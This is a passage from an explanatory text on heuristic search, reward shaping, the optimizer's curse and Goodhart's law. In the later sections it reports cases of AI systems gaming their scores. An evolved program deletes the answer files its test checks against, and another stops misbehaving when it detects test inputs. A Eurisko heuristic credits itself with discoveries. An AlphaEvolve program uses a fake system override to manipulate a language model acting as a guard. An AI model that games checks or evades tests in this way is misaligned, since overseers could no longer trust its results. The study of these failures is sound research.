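*h* is zero at a goal, so every path from the start to a goal becomes shorter by *h*(start), and the shortest path stays the shortest. The new length of a path to any other state is A\*'s score *f* minus *h*(start). Dijkstra's algorithm on the new lengths therefore explores states in the same order as A\* on the old ones, apart from ties.

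The new costs are non-negative exactly when *h* is consistent, because consistency means that *h* never drops by more than the cost of a step. A\* with a consistent heuristic is therefore Dijkstra's algorithm run on the new costs.

In the 8-puzzle with the summed distance, a slide that moves a tile closer to home has a new cost of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that moves a tile further away has a new cost of 1 + 1 = 2. The starting board has a summed distance of 16, so a solution with *b* slides away from home needs 16 + *b* slides towards it. Its length is 16 + 2*b* and its new cost is 2*b*, so finding the shortest solution means finding one with the fewest slides away from home.

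When *h* is inconsistent, some new costs are negative. On Hart and colleagues' road map, the start has an estimate of 8 and a city 6 units away has an estimate of 1, so the road between them gets a new cost of 6 + 1 − 8 = −1. Dijkstra's algorithm may then explore a state before it has found the lowest-cost path to it, which is why A\* sometimes has to return to explored states.

An estimate that is too high does not change which path is cheapest either. In the two-route graph from the section on A\*, the estimates were 4 for A and 1 for B. Taking the estimate at S as 2, the new costs are:

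```
S --( 3)-- A --(-3)-- G      total 0
S --( 0)-- B --( 1)-- G      total 1
```

The total cost of the route through A is still lower by 1. But the step to A adds 3 to the cost, and the search would subtract that 3 only on the next step. It therefore accepts G at a cost of 1 without exploring A. The mistake comes from stopping too early, and a search that compared both totals before stopping would choose the route through A.

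### Choosing a potential

The best potential is the true value of each state, meaning the largest expected total reward from there on. The value of every state under the new rewards is then zero, and the program can judge an action by its immediate result. In classical search, the counterpart is a heuristic equal to the true remaining cost. Every step on a lowest-cost path then has a new cost of zero, and the new cost of any other step is the amount it adds to the total cost of reaching the goal.

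A designer who knew the true values would not need to train the program, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them. Ng and colleagues tested one such estimate on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was the negative of the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for moves that went astray. They also tried a potential half that size.

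A second task required the program to visit four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. For a state in which the program had completed *n* of the five stages, they used

```
Φ(s) = -t(5 - n - 0.5) / 5
```

where *t* is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The 0.5 treats the program as halfway through its current stage, so after two stages the potential is −*t*/2. This is a count of unfinished subgoals. In the Sussman anomaly, a program that insisted on keeping each finished subgoal got stuck, but used as a potential such a count cannot make an unfinished task the best outcome.

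People still write potentials by hand. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the potentials in some large practical tasks as heavily handcrafted from prior knowledge. Potentials can also come from a model that interprets images and text, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). That method can keep improving the potential during training without losing the guarantee. The terms still cancel if the number the bonus adds on arrival at a state is the same number it subtracts on leaving.

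*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for programs that prove theorems in Lean, which rises along the correct part of a proof and collapses at the first error. The paper treats this potential as a model of a good training signal and claims no formal guarantee from it, since the true values are unknown. A guarantee could still hold without them, because the theorem applies to any Φ as long as the bonus keeps the exact form.

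Many rewards based on distance do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) cites a 2026 drone study by Zhang and colleagues that compared two such rewards. At the highest speed, 43.75 per cent of flights succeeded when the reward used the shortest path around obstacles, and none did when it used the straight-line distance. The shortest-path reward improved results, but it lacked the guarantee because it was not in the exact potential form.

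### The same best policy, different learning

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that a program will find that policy, or find it sooner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in two mazes, each on a 9 × 9 grid with a single opening in a barrier. The barrier was a wall in one maze and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The program saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells around it and had 324 steps to reach the goal.

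They compared four rewards. The first paid only for reaching the goal. Two more added a potential-based bonus, one using the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest path around the barrier. The last used the straight-line distance but, like the early bicycle reward, paid for approaching the goal and charged nothing for moving away. Each combination in the table had ten runs of three million steps:

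| Bonus | Success at the end, lava, 7 × 7 view | Early attempts ending in lava, 7 × 7 view | Success at the end, wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% | 93% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% | 68% |
| Approach only | 0% | 7.7% | not tested |

The approach-only bonus failed in all 20 runs across the two mazes, and the trained programs went in loops in almost every attempt. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and can give about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The straight-line potential used the same distances and most of its runs learned the task, so the form of the bonus caused the failures.

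In the lava maze, the shortest-path potential helped because it led programs through the opening, which they often failed to find without a bonus. The straight-line potential ignores the barrier, and its results did not differ reliably from those with no bonus. The evidence that the shortest-path potential beat having no bonus was borderline with the larger view but clearer with the smaller one.

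The wall maze with the smaller view gave the opposite result. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten runs without a bonus learned. Ten runs are too few to be sure that the potential caused the failures, but the failed runs are odd enough to need an explanation.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. Their potential was −1 at the start and γ was 0.99, so a program that stayed there received −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 on every step. Over an infinite run, these discounted bonuses would add up to 1, the same as on a path to the goal, so the theorem would still hold. But their learning method also responds to rewards over shorter stretches and rescales them, and in the failed runs an attempt that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that succeeded. To test the explanation, they added 1 to the potential everywhere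 except at final states, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unresolved.

### The end of an attempt

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever a path ends. Suppose a task has two exits with rewards of 10 and 8, and the designer gives them potentials of 1 and 4. With γ = 1, the totals are 11 − Φ(*s0*) and 12 − Φ(*s0*), so the worse exit has the higher total. Setting both potentials to zero makes the totals 10 − Φ(*s0*) and 8 − Φ(*s0*), which restores the correct order.

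An attempt that runs out of time has not reached a final state in this sense, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential there unchanged. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term after 324 steps is about 4 per cent of the last state's potential, so it could change the ranking of policies only slightly.

Setting the potential to zero can draw a program into the lava while it is still learning. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential in the lava maze is about −0.5, so stepping into the lava, where the potential is zero, earns a bonus of about 0.5. The best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the discounted bonuses come to the same total whether the program dies or arrives, so the reward for arriving still makes the goal the better outcome. But the program encounters the large bonus for the lava before it has learned this. In the first 500,000 steps of training,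 53 per cent of attempts with this potential ended in lava, compared with 23 per cent without a bonus. In a simulation these deaths only waste time, but on a physical robot they could matter more than the quality of the final policy.

### When the original reward is wrong

A potential-based bonus preserves the best policies of the original reward, including any that the designer did not want. If the original reward only rewards a delivery robot for arriving quickly, with no penalty for driving over flower beds, the best policy crosses them where that is faster, with or without the bonus.

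Potential-based shaping cannot supply a missing goal either. Suppose Randløv and Alstrøm had kept only the penalty for falling and added a potential based on the distance to the target. Every ride without a fall would earn the same discounted total, so circling for ever would score the same as reaching the target. To make arrival the best outcome, they would have had to reward it in the original objective.

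## How stronger search selects errors in the score

A mistake in a reward or score does more harm under stronger search, because a larger search encounters more overrated candidates. The effect requires only a program that keeps the highest-scoring of many imperfectly scored candidates. Unlike game-tree pathology, it doesn't require an opponent or a tree of moves.

### The best of *n* candidates

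Suppose that each candidate has a true value, but the program sees only a score:

```
score = value + error
```

Suppose value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A randomly chosen candidate's score is then as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest score among many candidates is usually too high, because candidates with positive errors are more likely to score highest.

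Value and error are independent, so their variances add, and the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Value and error have the same distribution and count equally in the sum, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's value therefore averages about 1.09, and its score overstates that value by the same amount on average.

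| Candidates compared | Winner's score | Winner's value | Highest value among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 4.38 |

With errors of this kind, a program always gains by comparing more candidates, although the winning score overstates the winner's value by a growing amount. Larger errors make the gain smaller. The winner's value divided by its score equals the variance of value across candidates divided by the variance of their scores. When the error has a standard deviation of 2, this ratio is one fifth, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of 5.61 but a value of only 1.12.

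### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this overstatement the **optimizer's curse** in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The gap comes entirely from picking the highest estimate.

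Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the decision-maker already knew about options of that type. In the model above, this means halving every score. Halving removes the bias from the estimate of the winner's value but keeps the scores in the same order, so the same candidate wins.

The correction changes the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose values still have a variance of 1, candidate A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and candidate B scores 2 with an error variance of 1/3. A's expected value is a quarter of its score, or 0.75, and B's is three quarters of its score, or 1.5, so B is the better choice. Rybka made a mistake of this type when it compared an exact 0 for a draw with an estimated +1. Discounting every score by the same proportion would not have helped, because half of +1 is still more than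 0.

### Rare, large errors

If errors are normally distributed, only about one candidate in a billion has a score more than six standard deviations too high. A fault in a scoring formula, however, may leave most scores unaffected and make a few enormously too high.

Suppose the score equals the value for all but one candidate in 10,000, and a fault adds a bonus to the score of each exception. Suppose also that the bonuses are so large, and vary so much in size, that the candidate with the largest bonus always wins. If the bonuses are unrelated to value, winners with a bonus have an average value of 0, the same as candidates picked at random.

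| Candidates compared | Chance that a faulty candidate wins | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A designer who tested this formula on a few hundred candidates would find it excellent, and better than the one with normal errors. With 100,000 candidates, the search does no better than choosing at random, although its winning scores are higher than in any smaller search.

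The sizes of the bonuses matter as well as their frequency. If every fault added the same large bonus, a search of a million candidates would include about a hundred faulty ones. It would pick the one with the highest value, about 2.5, so the average value would rise again after falling.

### When more selection stops helping

The outcome depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved this for several distributions, taking value and error to be independent:

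| Value | Error | What happens to value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |

If errors follow an exponential distribution, each extra unit of size divides their probability by the same factor. If they follow a power law, the probability falls by a fixed factor each time the size doubles, so very large errors are much more common.

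The difference comes from how much of its advantage a good candidate keeps as the threshold rises. To pass a threshold of *m*, a candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least *m* − 1, and a candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least *m*. With an exponential error, the good candidate is more likely to pass by a factor that doesn't depend on *m*, so raising the threshold doesn't increase its advantage. With a power-law error, the advantage shrinks towards nothing as *m* rises. For one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, the good candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass when *m* is 2, but only 1.3 times as likely when *m* is 10 and 1.03 times when *m* is 100. With a normal error, the advantage grows with *m*, so stricter selection keeps working.

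If value and error both follow power laws, a high score remains excellent evidence of high value as long as value has the thicker tail, meaning that very good candidates are more common than very large errors. If error has the thicker tail, score and value become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggested that when the error in the score has a thick tail, it can be counterproductive to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and value. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping only the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is only a rough guide, since normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection. But an ordinary search takes the best of thousands or millions of candidates, so a high correlation in a random sample is weak evidence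 that the chosen candidate will be good.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrated this with a simulated recommender that adjusts what it shows after each answer from a user. The score underestimated how far a user's tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the score and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. True satisfaction was 56,539 for the best version and 986 for the version with the highest score. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommenders.

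### When the error depends on the value

In practice, value and error are often related, because bad candidates' scores may be open to larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worst case in which the expected value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is thickest for the worst candidates, so the highest scores increasingly belong to them.

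Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two further cases without assuming independence. In one, value and error are both normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. When the program keeps only candidates with a score above a high threshold *m*, their expected value is approximately

```
m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)
```

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula gives half of *m*, as in the best-of-*n* calculation. Majka and El-Mhamdi assumed that value varies more than error, which keeps *a* + *c* positive, so value rises with the threshold. Without this assumption, stricter selection can make the result worse even when errors are normally distributed. For example, if *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the formula gives −*m*/4.

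In the other case, the error has a thick tail and tends to be largest when value is near its minimum of zero. Selecting for a high score then drives value towards zero. Value falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because a large error then requires an even smaller value. Tail thickness alone therefore does not determine the result, but the example is specially constructed, and Majka and El-Mhamdi did not derive a general rule for dependent errors.

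### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The best-known version of **Goodhart's law** comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, each of which can occur in a search. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

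**Regressional Goodhart** is the selection of favourable errors, as in the best-of-*n* table. It occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. When Sadikov and colleagues added random errors to the evaluations in the king-and-rook endgame, White's search selected the errors that made checkmate look closer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest mechanism to beat, using Bayesian reasoning.

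**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation leads to cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the 8-puzzle, a lower summed distance usually means a shorter solution. But a board with two reversed pairs of neighbours, one in the top row and one in the bottom, can have a total of only 4 and still need at least eight slides, because one tile in each pair has to leave its row and come back. Such boards are rare in a random sample, but a search for low totals is more likely to find them.

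**Causal Goodhart** occurs when proxy and goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Suppose a chess programmer notices that winners give more checks than losers and adds points for each check. Winners can give many checks partly because they already control the squares around the enemy king. Giving needless checks raises the program's score without gaining that control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with learned scores for written answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the score may come to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

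**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent that exploits the measure, as Nakamura did when he gave up his rooks to Rybka.

### A proxy that helps at first

Extremal failures can follow a long period of improvement. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happened in small artificial tasks, including grids, cliff walks and random networks of states. They generated a true reward and another reward at random, blended the two into a series of proxies, and optimised each with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, and people don't design proxies at random, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail.

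Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically why the true reward falls. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. At first, moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. When the program reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

A budget produces the same effect. Suppose a program has 3 units of a resource to use on two features, *x* and *y*. Each *x* uses 1 unit and each *y* uses 2. Only *y* has value, but the score is *x* + *y*.

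| Stage | *x* | *y* | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The budget runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest score | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

While money remains, the program increases both features equally, which raises the score fastest. Once the money runs out, it can raise the score only by trading each unit of *y* for two units of *x*. The score here includes a worthless feature but has no random errors. Including that feature does no harm until the two features compete.

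### Eurisko and digital evolution

Scores that failed in real searches had two kinds of fault. Some measured the wrong thing, so they would have rewarded an unwanted result even if calculated perfectly. Others were calculated incorrectly, so they differed from the quantity the designer had chosen.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko searched for new concepts and new heuristics, its rules for deciding what to try. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic helped to produce something valuable. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created soon reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

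Rewarding heuristics for their discoveries was a reasonable idea, but Eurisko calculated their worth from false records. This fault was hard to repair because the heuristics could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added to it. He eventually prevented them from changing a small part of the program.

Eurisko also designed fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller, and Lenat won with them in 1981 and 1982. The fleets looked absurd to experienced players but exploited oddities in the tournament's rules. This was a success rather than a scoring fault, because the aim was to win under those rules.

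In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues collected similar stories from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures. Their cases include both kinds of fault:

| What the researchers wanted | What the program scored | What won | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that jump | The highest point their centre of gravity reached | Tall bodies that stood still | Wrong thing |
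| The same, after a correction | The highest point reached by the block that started lowest | Tall bodies that toppled over and swung that block upwards | Wrong thing |
| Fast swimmers | Speed in a simulator with rough arithmetic | Bodies that twitched small parts and gained speed from calculation errors | Wrong calculation |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that returned an empty list | Wrong thing |
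| A program with the right output | Agreement with stored answer files | A program that deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect scores | Wrong calculation |

Repairing one loophole may not be enough. With the jumping creatures, the correction stopped tall bodies from scoring well by standing still, but they could still score well by falling. The collection shows that such faults occur in many settings, but it can't show how often, because researchers tend to remember and retell striking failures.

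### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for good programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator supplied by the user runs and scores the new versions, and the next round builds on the high scorers. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. In their usual setup, each program was itself a search with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could. One call to the language model could therefore produce a program that compared millions of objects, which made the search more likely to find any that the evaluator scored too highly.

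According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems and matched it on 36. To get such results, Georgiev and colleagues had to repair several evaluators. One problem asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The researchers wanted a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

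Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, described the failure in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The first evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another, so the differences between their distances fell within the evaluator's tolerance. The researchers had chosen the right condition, equal distances, but the tolerance made the program's test for it unreliable. This is also an extremal failure, because a tiny difference means that two distances are nearly equal only when the points are reasonably far apart.

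Georgiev and colleagues then fixed the polygon's overall size and divided the error in the distances by the square of its shortest side. Making that side a thousand times shorter multiplied the penalty for a given error by a million. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three equidistant neighbours, as mathematicians already had, but none in which every vertex had four.

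In another experiment, evolved programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions by asking questions. The questions were answered by a cheap language model that knew the function but was instructed never to reveal it completely. After a while, the best programs worded their questions so that the model would mention the formula in its reply. The score was meant to count functions identified within the rules, but the evaluator didn't enforce the rules, so the fault was in how the score was calculated. Restricting the replies to "yes" or "no" closed the loophole, although the model still often answered wrongly.

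Georgiev and colleagues also tried a logic puzzle about three guards, one of whom always lies, with a prize of 110 dollars behind one of three doors. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that was logically certain to win the prize, but it averaged only 83 dollars because the models answered its convoluted questions incorrectly. Later versions changed the wording, and the one that reached 110 announced a fake system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The score was a flawed test of logic from the start, since a logically perfect strategy did not get full marks. Further search could not improve the logic, so it improved the manipulation of the guards.

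Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, covers both kinds of fault. If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one part and ignore the rest, like the program that used its budget on *x*. It may also break a rule when the gain is greater than the penalty. In both cases the evaluator adds up the numbers correctly, but the total doesn't reflect what the user wanted. The guide also warns of faults in the calculation, where some inputs make the evaluator return a falsely high score, for example through rounding errors.

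Google Cloud advises users to lower the weight of a dominant part or greatly increase the penalty. A more reliable method is to make the penalty larger than any possible gain. Georgiev and colleagues did this when choosing numbers from 1 to *N* so that no two form a forbidden pair. Their score was the fraction of the numbers chosen minus the number of forbidden pairs. The fraction can't exceed 1, and each forbidden pair subtracts 1, so any positive score guarantees a valid set. Shannon's weight of 200 for the king works in the same way.

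### Limiting the selection

One response to errors in a score is to search less. With the rare faults described above, average value is highest at roughly 900 candidates, so stopping there avoids most of the harm. But the designer has to know roughly how common the faults are. With normal errors, stopping early only loses value. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

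**Quantilisation**, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection in a different way. The program ranks a pool of candidates and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, rather than taking the best. No candidate is then more than 1/*q* times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random choice from the whole pool. If one candidate in 10,000 is faulty, a random choice from the top 1 per cent is faulty at most 1 per cent of the time, however large the scoring errors are. More generally, if a random choice from the pool has expected harm *c*, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most *c*/*q*.

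For a pool of 100,000 candidates, the two models give these average values:

| Rule | Normal errors | Rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 3.10 | 0.00 |
| Compare only 1,000 and take the highest | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| Pick at random from the top 0.1% | 2.38 | 3.06 |

The table shows how much quantilisation loses when the errors are harmless and how much it gains when they are harmful. It suits problems with many good candidates and a few disastrous ones. In a chess position where only one of thirty moves avoids mate, a random choice from the best three would usually lose. The guarantee also assumes that a random choice from the pool would be fairly safe. AlphaEvolve generates new programs from earlier high scorers, so faulty programs can become common in the pool, and picking at random in the last round would not undo that.

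### Checking the winner again

A **held-out check** tests the winner on data that played no part in the search. In the model with normal errors, the best of 100 candidates scores 3.55. If the program scores it again with a new, independent error, the second score averages 1.77, the candidate's true value, so the check reveals the overstatement. But if the designer uses the check to choose among many winners, the selection effect starts again. This happened to some extent when Gestrin and Seipp picked the evolved heuristics that did best on the test tasks.

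A check also fails if the new data have the same weakness as the old. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a measure of progress in a geometry problem. Repeating an operation called a blow-up can remove the sharp points of a shape. To show that this process always ends, Bérczi wanted a ranking of shapes that would eventually go down, with only limited delays.

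In early runs, some of the ranking functions used clues about how long the process had been running, such as the number of surfaces created so far. The score checked only that a function went down every time, so a function could score well by counting steps, without measuring how complicated the shape was. More examples would not have exposed this, because a count of steps goes down on those too. Bérczi restricted the inputs and required identical inputs to give identical outputs.

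A later function passed all 71 test cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on it. He enlarged the set to 100 difficult cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found another function that passed them all. He presents this result as support for two new conjectures, not as a proof.

Selection can also favour programs that evade the check. In one case from the digital-evolution collection, Charles Ofria tested mutated programs in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received inputs typical of the test, but copied themselves quickly elsewhere. Ofria had to make the inputs in the two environments match.

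### Exact verification

A search cannot exploit rounding errors or tolerances if the evaluator has none. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. Where uncertainty remains, the evaluator should assume the worst case.

The moving-sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. An evaluator that checks the sofa only at separate moments could accept one that cuts through a wall between checks. The evaluator used with AlphaEvolve therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02 per cent of the best possible area. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with an estimated volume of 1.84 and a proven volume of at least 1.81. Even the proven volume was higher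 than the estimates for two earlier candidates, which were about 1.74 and 1.77.

A proof can sometimes cover infinitely many cases. For a problem about small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the set's size, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked it by hand.

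Exact checking removes calculation errors but doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Georgiev and colleagues showed the difference with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of an *n* × *n* grid. Their prompt asked for a method that worked for every *n*, but they scored the programs only on values of *n* that were perfect squares, such as 36. The evaluator counted the tiles exactly, and AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for every perfect square. For other values of *n*, the same program found the best arrangement only sometimes.

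## Which objective does such a system have?

AlphaEvolve's tiling method was reliable only for the grid sizes that its score covered, so it seems natural to conclude that the score was the system's real objective. The same reasoning would make the summed distance the objective of an 8-puzzle program, although the program accepts only the solved board. The argument behind both conclusions has two premises:

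1. If a system searches for whatever scores high on a function it represents explicitly, that function is its objective.
2. A search program represents its evaluation function explicitly and ranks candidates by it.

The first premise follows a widely used definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an **optimiser** if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on how the system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but compares no alternatives, so it is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it was. Planning programs also qualify, because they search through possible plans.

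The second premise is ambiguous about what a candidate is. Hubinger and colleagues describe an optimiser's objective as the criterion it uses to select between possible *outputs*. A\* outputs a path. Its heuristic ranks the states to explore next, but the goal test and path cost decide which path it returns, so the heuristic isn't the objective in this sense, even though it is explicit. By contrast, a chess program that stops at a fixed depth outputs a move, and the evaluation function selects that move.

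The word "explicitly" is informative only if it means that the program computes the function and uses it to choose among several candidates. The General Problem Solver has no score to maximise, but its goal test can be rewritten as a function that gives 1 to a matching object and 0 to any other. If every such rewriting counted, the definition would exclude nothing, since any program can be described as searching for its own output, with a score of 1 for whatever it returns.

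### Changing the score in four programs

Changing the evaluation function and running the program again is a direct way to find out what the function decides. The change may lead to a different result, or it may only affect how much work the program does to reach the same one.

| Program | What changes | Effect with ample time and memory | Effect when they run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | One consistent heuristic replaces another | Effort only, apart from the choice between equally cheap paths | Whether it finds a path |
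| General Problem Solver | The ranking of differences | The route, and whether it finds a solution | The same |
| Hill climbing without a goal test | Which states score higher | Where it stops | How far it gets |
| Chess search | The values of the pieces | Effort only, apart from the choice between equally good moves | The move it plays |

A\* finds an 8-puzzle solution of the same length whether its heuristic is the summed distance of the tiles from their goal positions, the misplaced-tile count, or a constant zero, because all three are consistent. This holds only if the search finishes before running out of memory or time. Given the same time per task, LeanPlan solved far more competition tasks with its heuristics than without guidance, so in many cases the heuristic determined whether it found a plan at all.

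More time would remove that effect. But when the discs in the Tower of Hanoi are ranked in the wrong order, the General Problem Solver gets stuck, and neither more time nor a faster computer would help it find a solution.

Hill climbing on a score has nothing else to select its result, but the connection is looser than it sounds. Suppose a program starts at A and can move one place left or right along this row:

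```
state     A    B    C    D    E
score     3    5    4    6    2
```

The program moves to B and stops. Raising D's score from 6 to 600 makes no difference, because the program never evaluates D. Raising C's score from 4 to 5.5 takes the program through C to D. Doubling every score changes nothing, since the order stays the same. The score is the program's objective by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the program optimises it poorly. Somebody who tested only the change at D would wrongly conclude that the score had no influence.

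Nim, unlike chess, is small enough to search to the end. The example in the section on position scores has piles of 3, 4 and 5 matches, and the player who takes the last match wins. One version of the program gives a position a higher score when fewer matches remain, and another does so when more remain.

| Search depth | Score favours few matches | Score favours many matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | Takes the whole pile of 5 | Takes a single match |
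| 12 plies | Takes two from the pile of 3 | Takes two from the pile of 3 |

Both moves chosen by one-ply search lose against a good opponent. A game can last at most twelve plies, so a twelve-ply search reaches the end of every line and finds the only winning move without using the score. The same code with the same score therefore plays for few matches on a slow machine and for the win on a fast one.

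This makes it awkward to say that a program has one objective. One could say that the objective changes with the depth of search, or that the program always plays to win and the score is its estimate of who is winning. On the first reading, Rybka succeeded in getting a higher score when it sacrificed pawns in Mexico City, while on the second it misjudged the position. The second reading has some support, because a known result replaces the score wherever the search reaches one. But where the search reaches none, nothing in the program corrects the estimate. "It plays for a high score" is therefore the safer description for predicting the next move.

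### Goals read from behaviour

Another approach ignores the code and infers the goal from what the system does. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a chess computer as his main example and describes three ways to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical events in the machine. From the *design stance*, one follows the steps of its program. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought that the best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was the intentional stance.

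Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In his view, whether the machine "really" has goals makes no difference to the prediction. People choose a stance for practical reasons, and the same person can treat the machine as a rational opponent during a game and as a piece of engineering when redesigning it.

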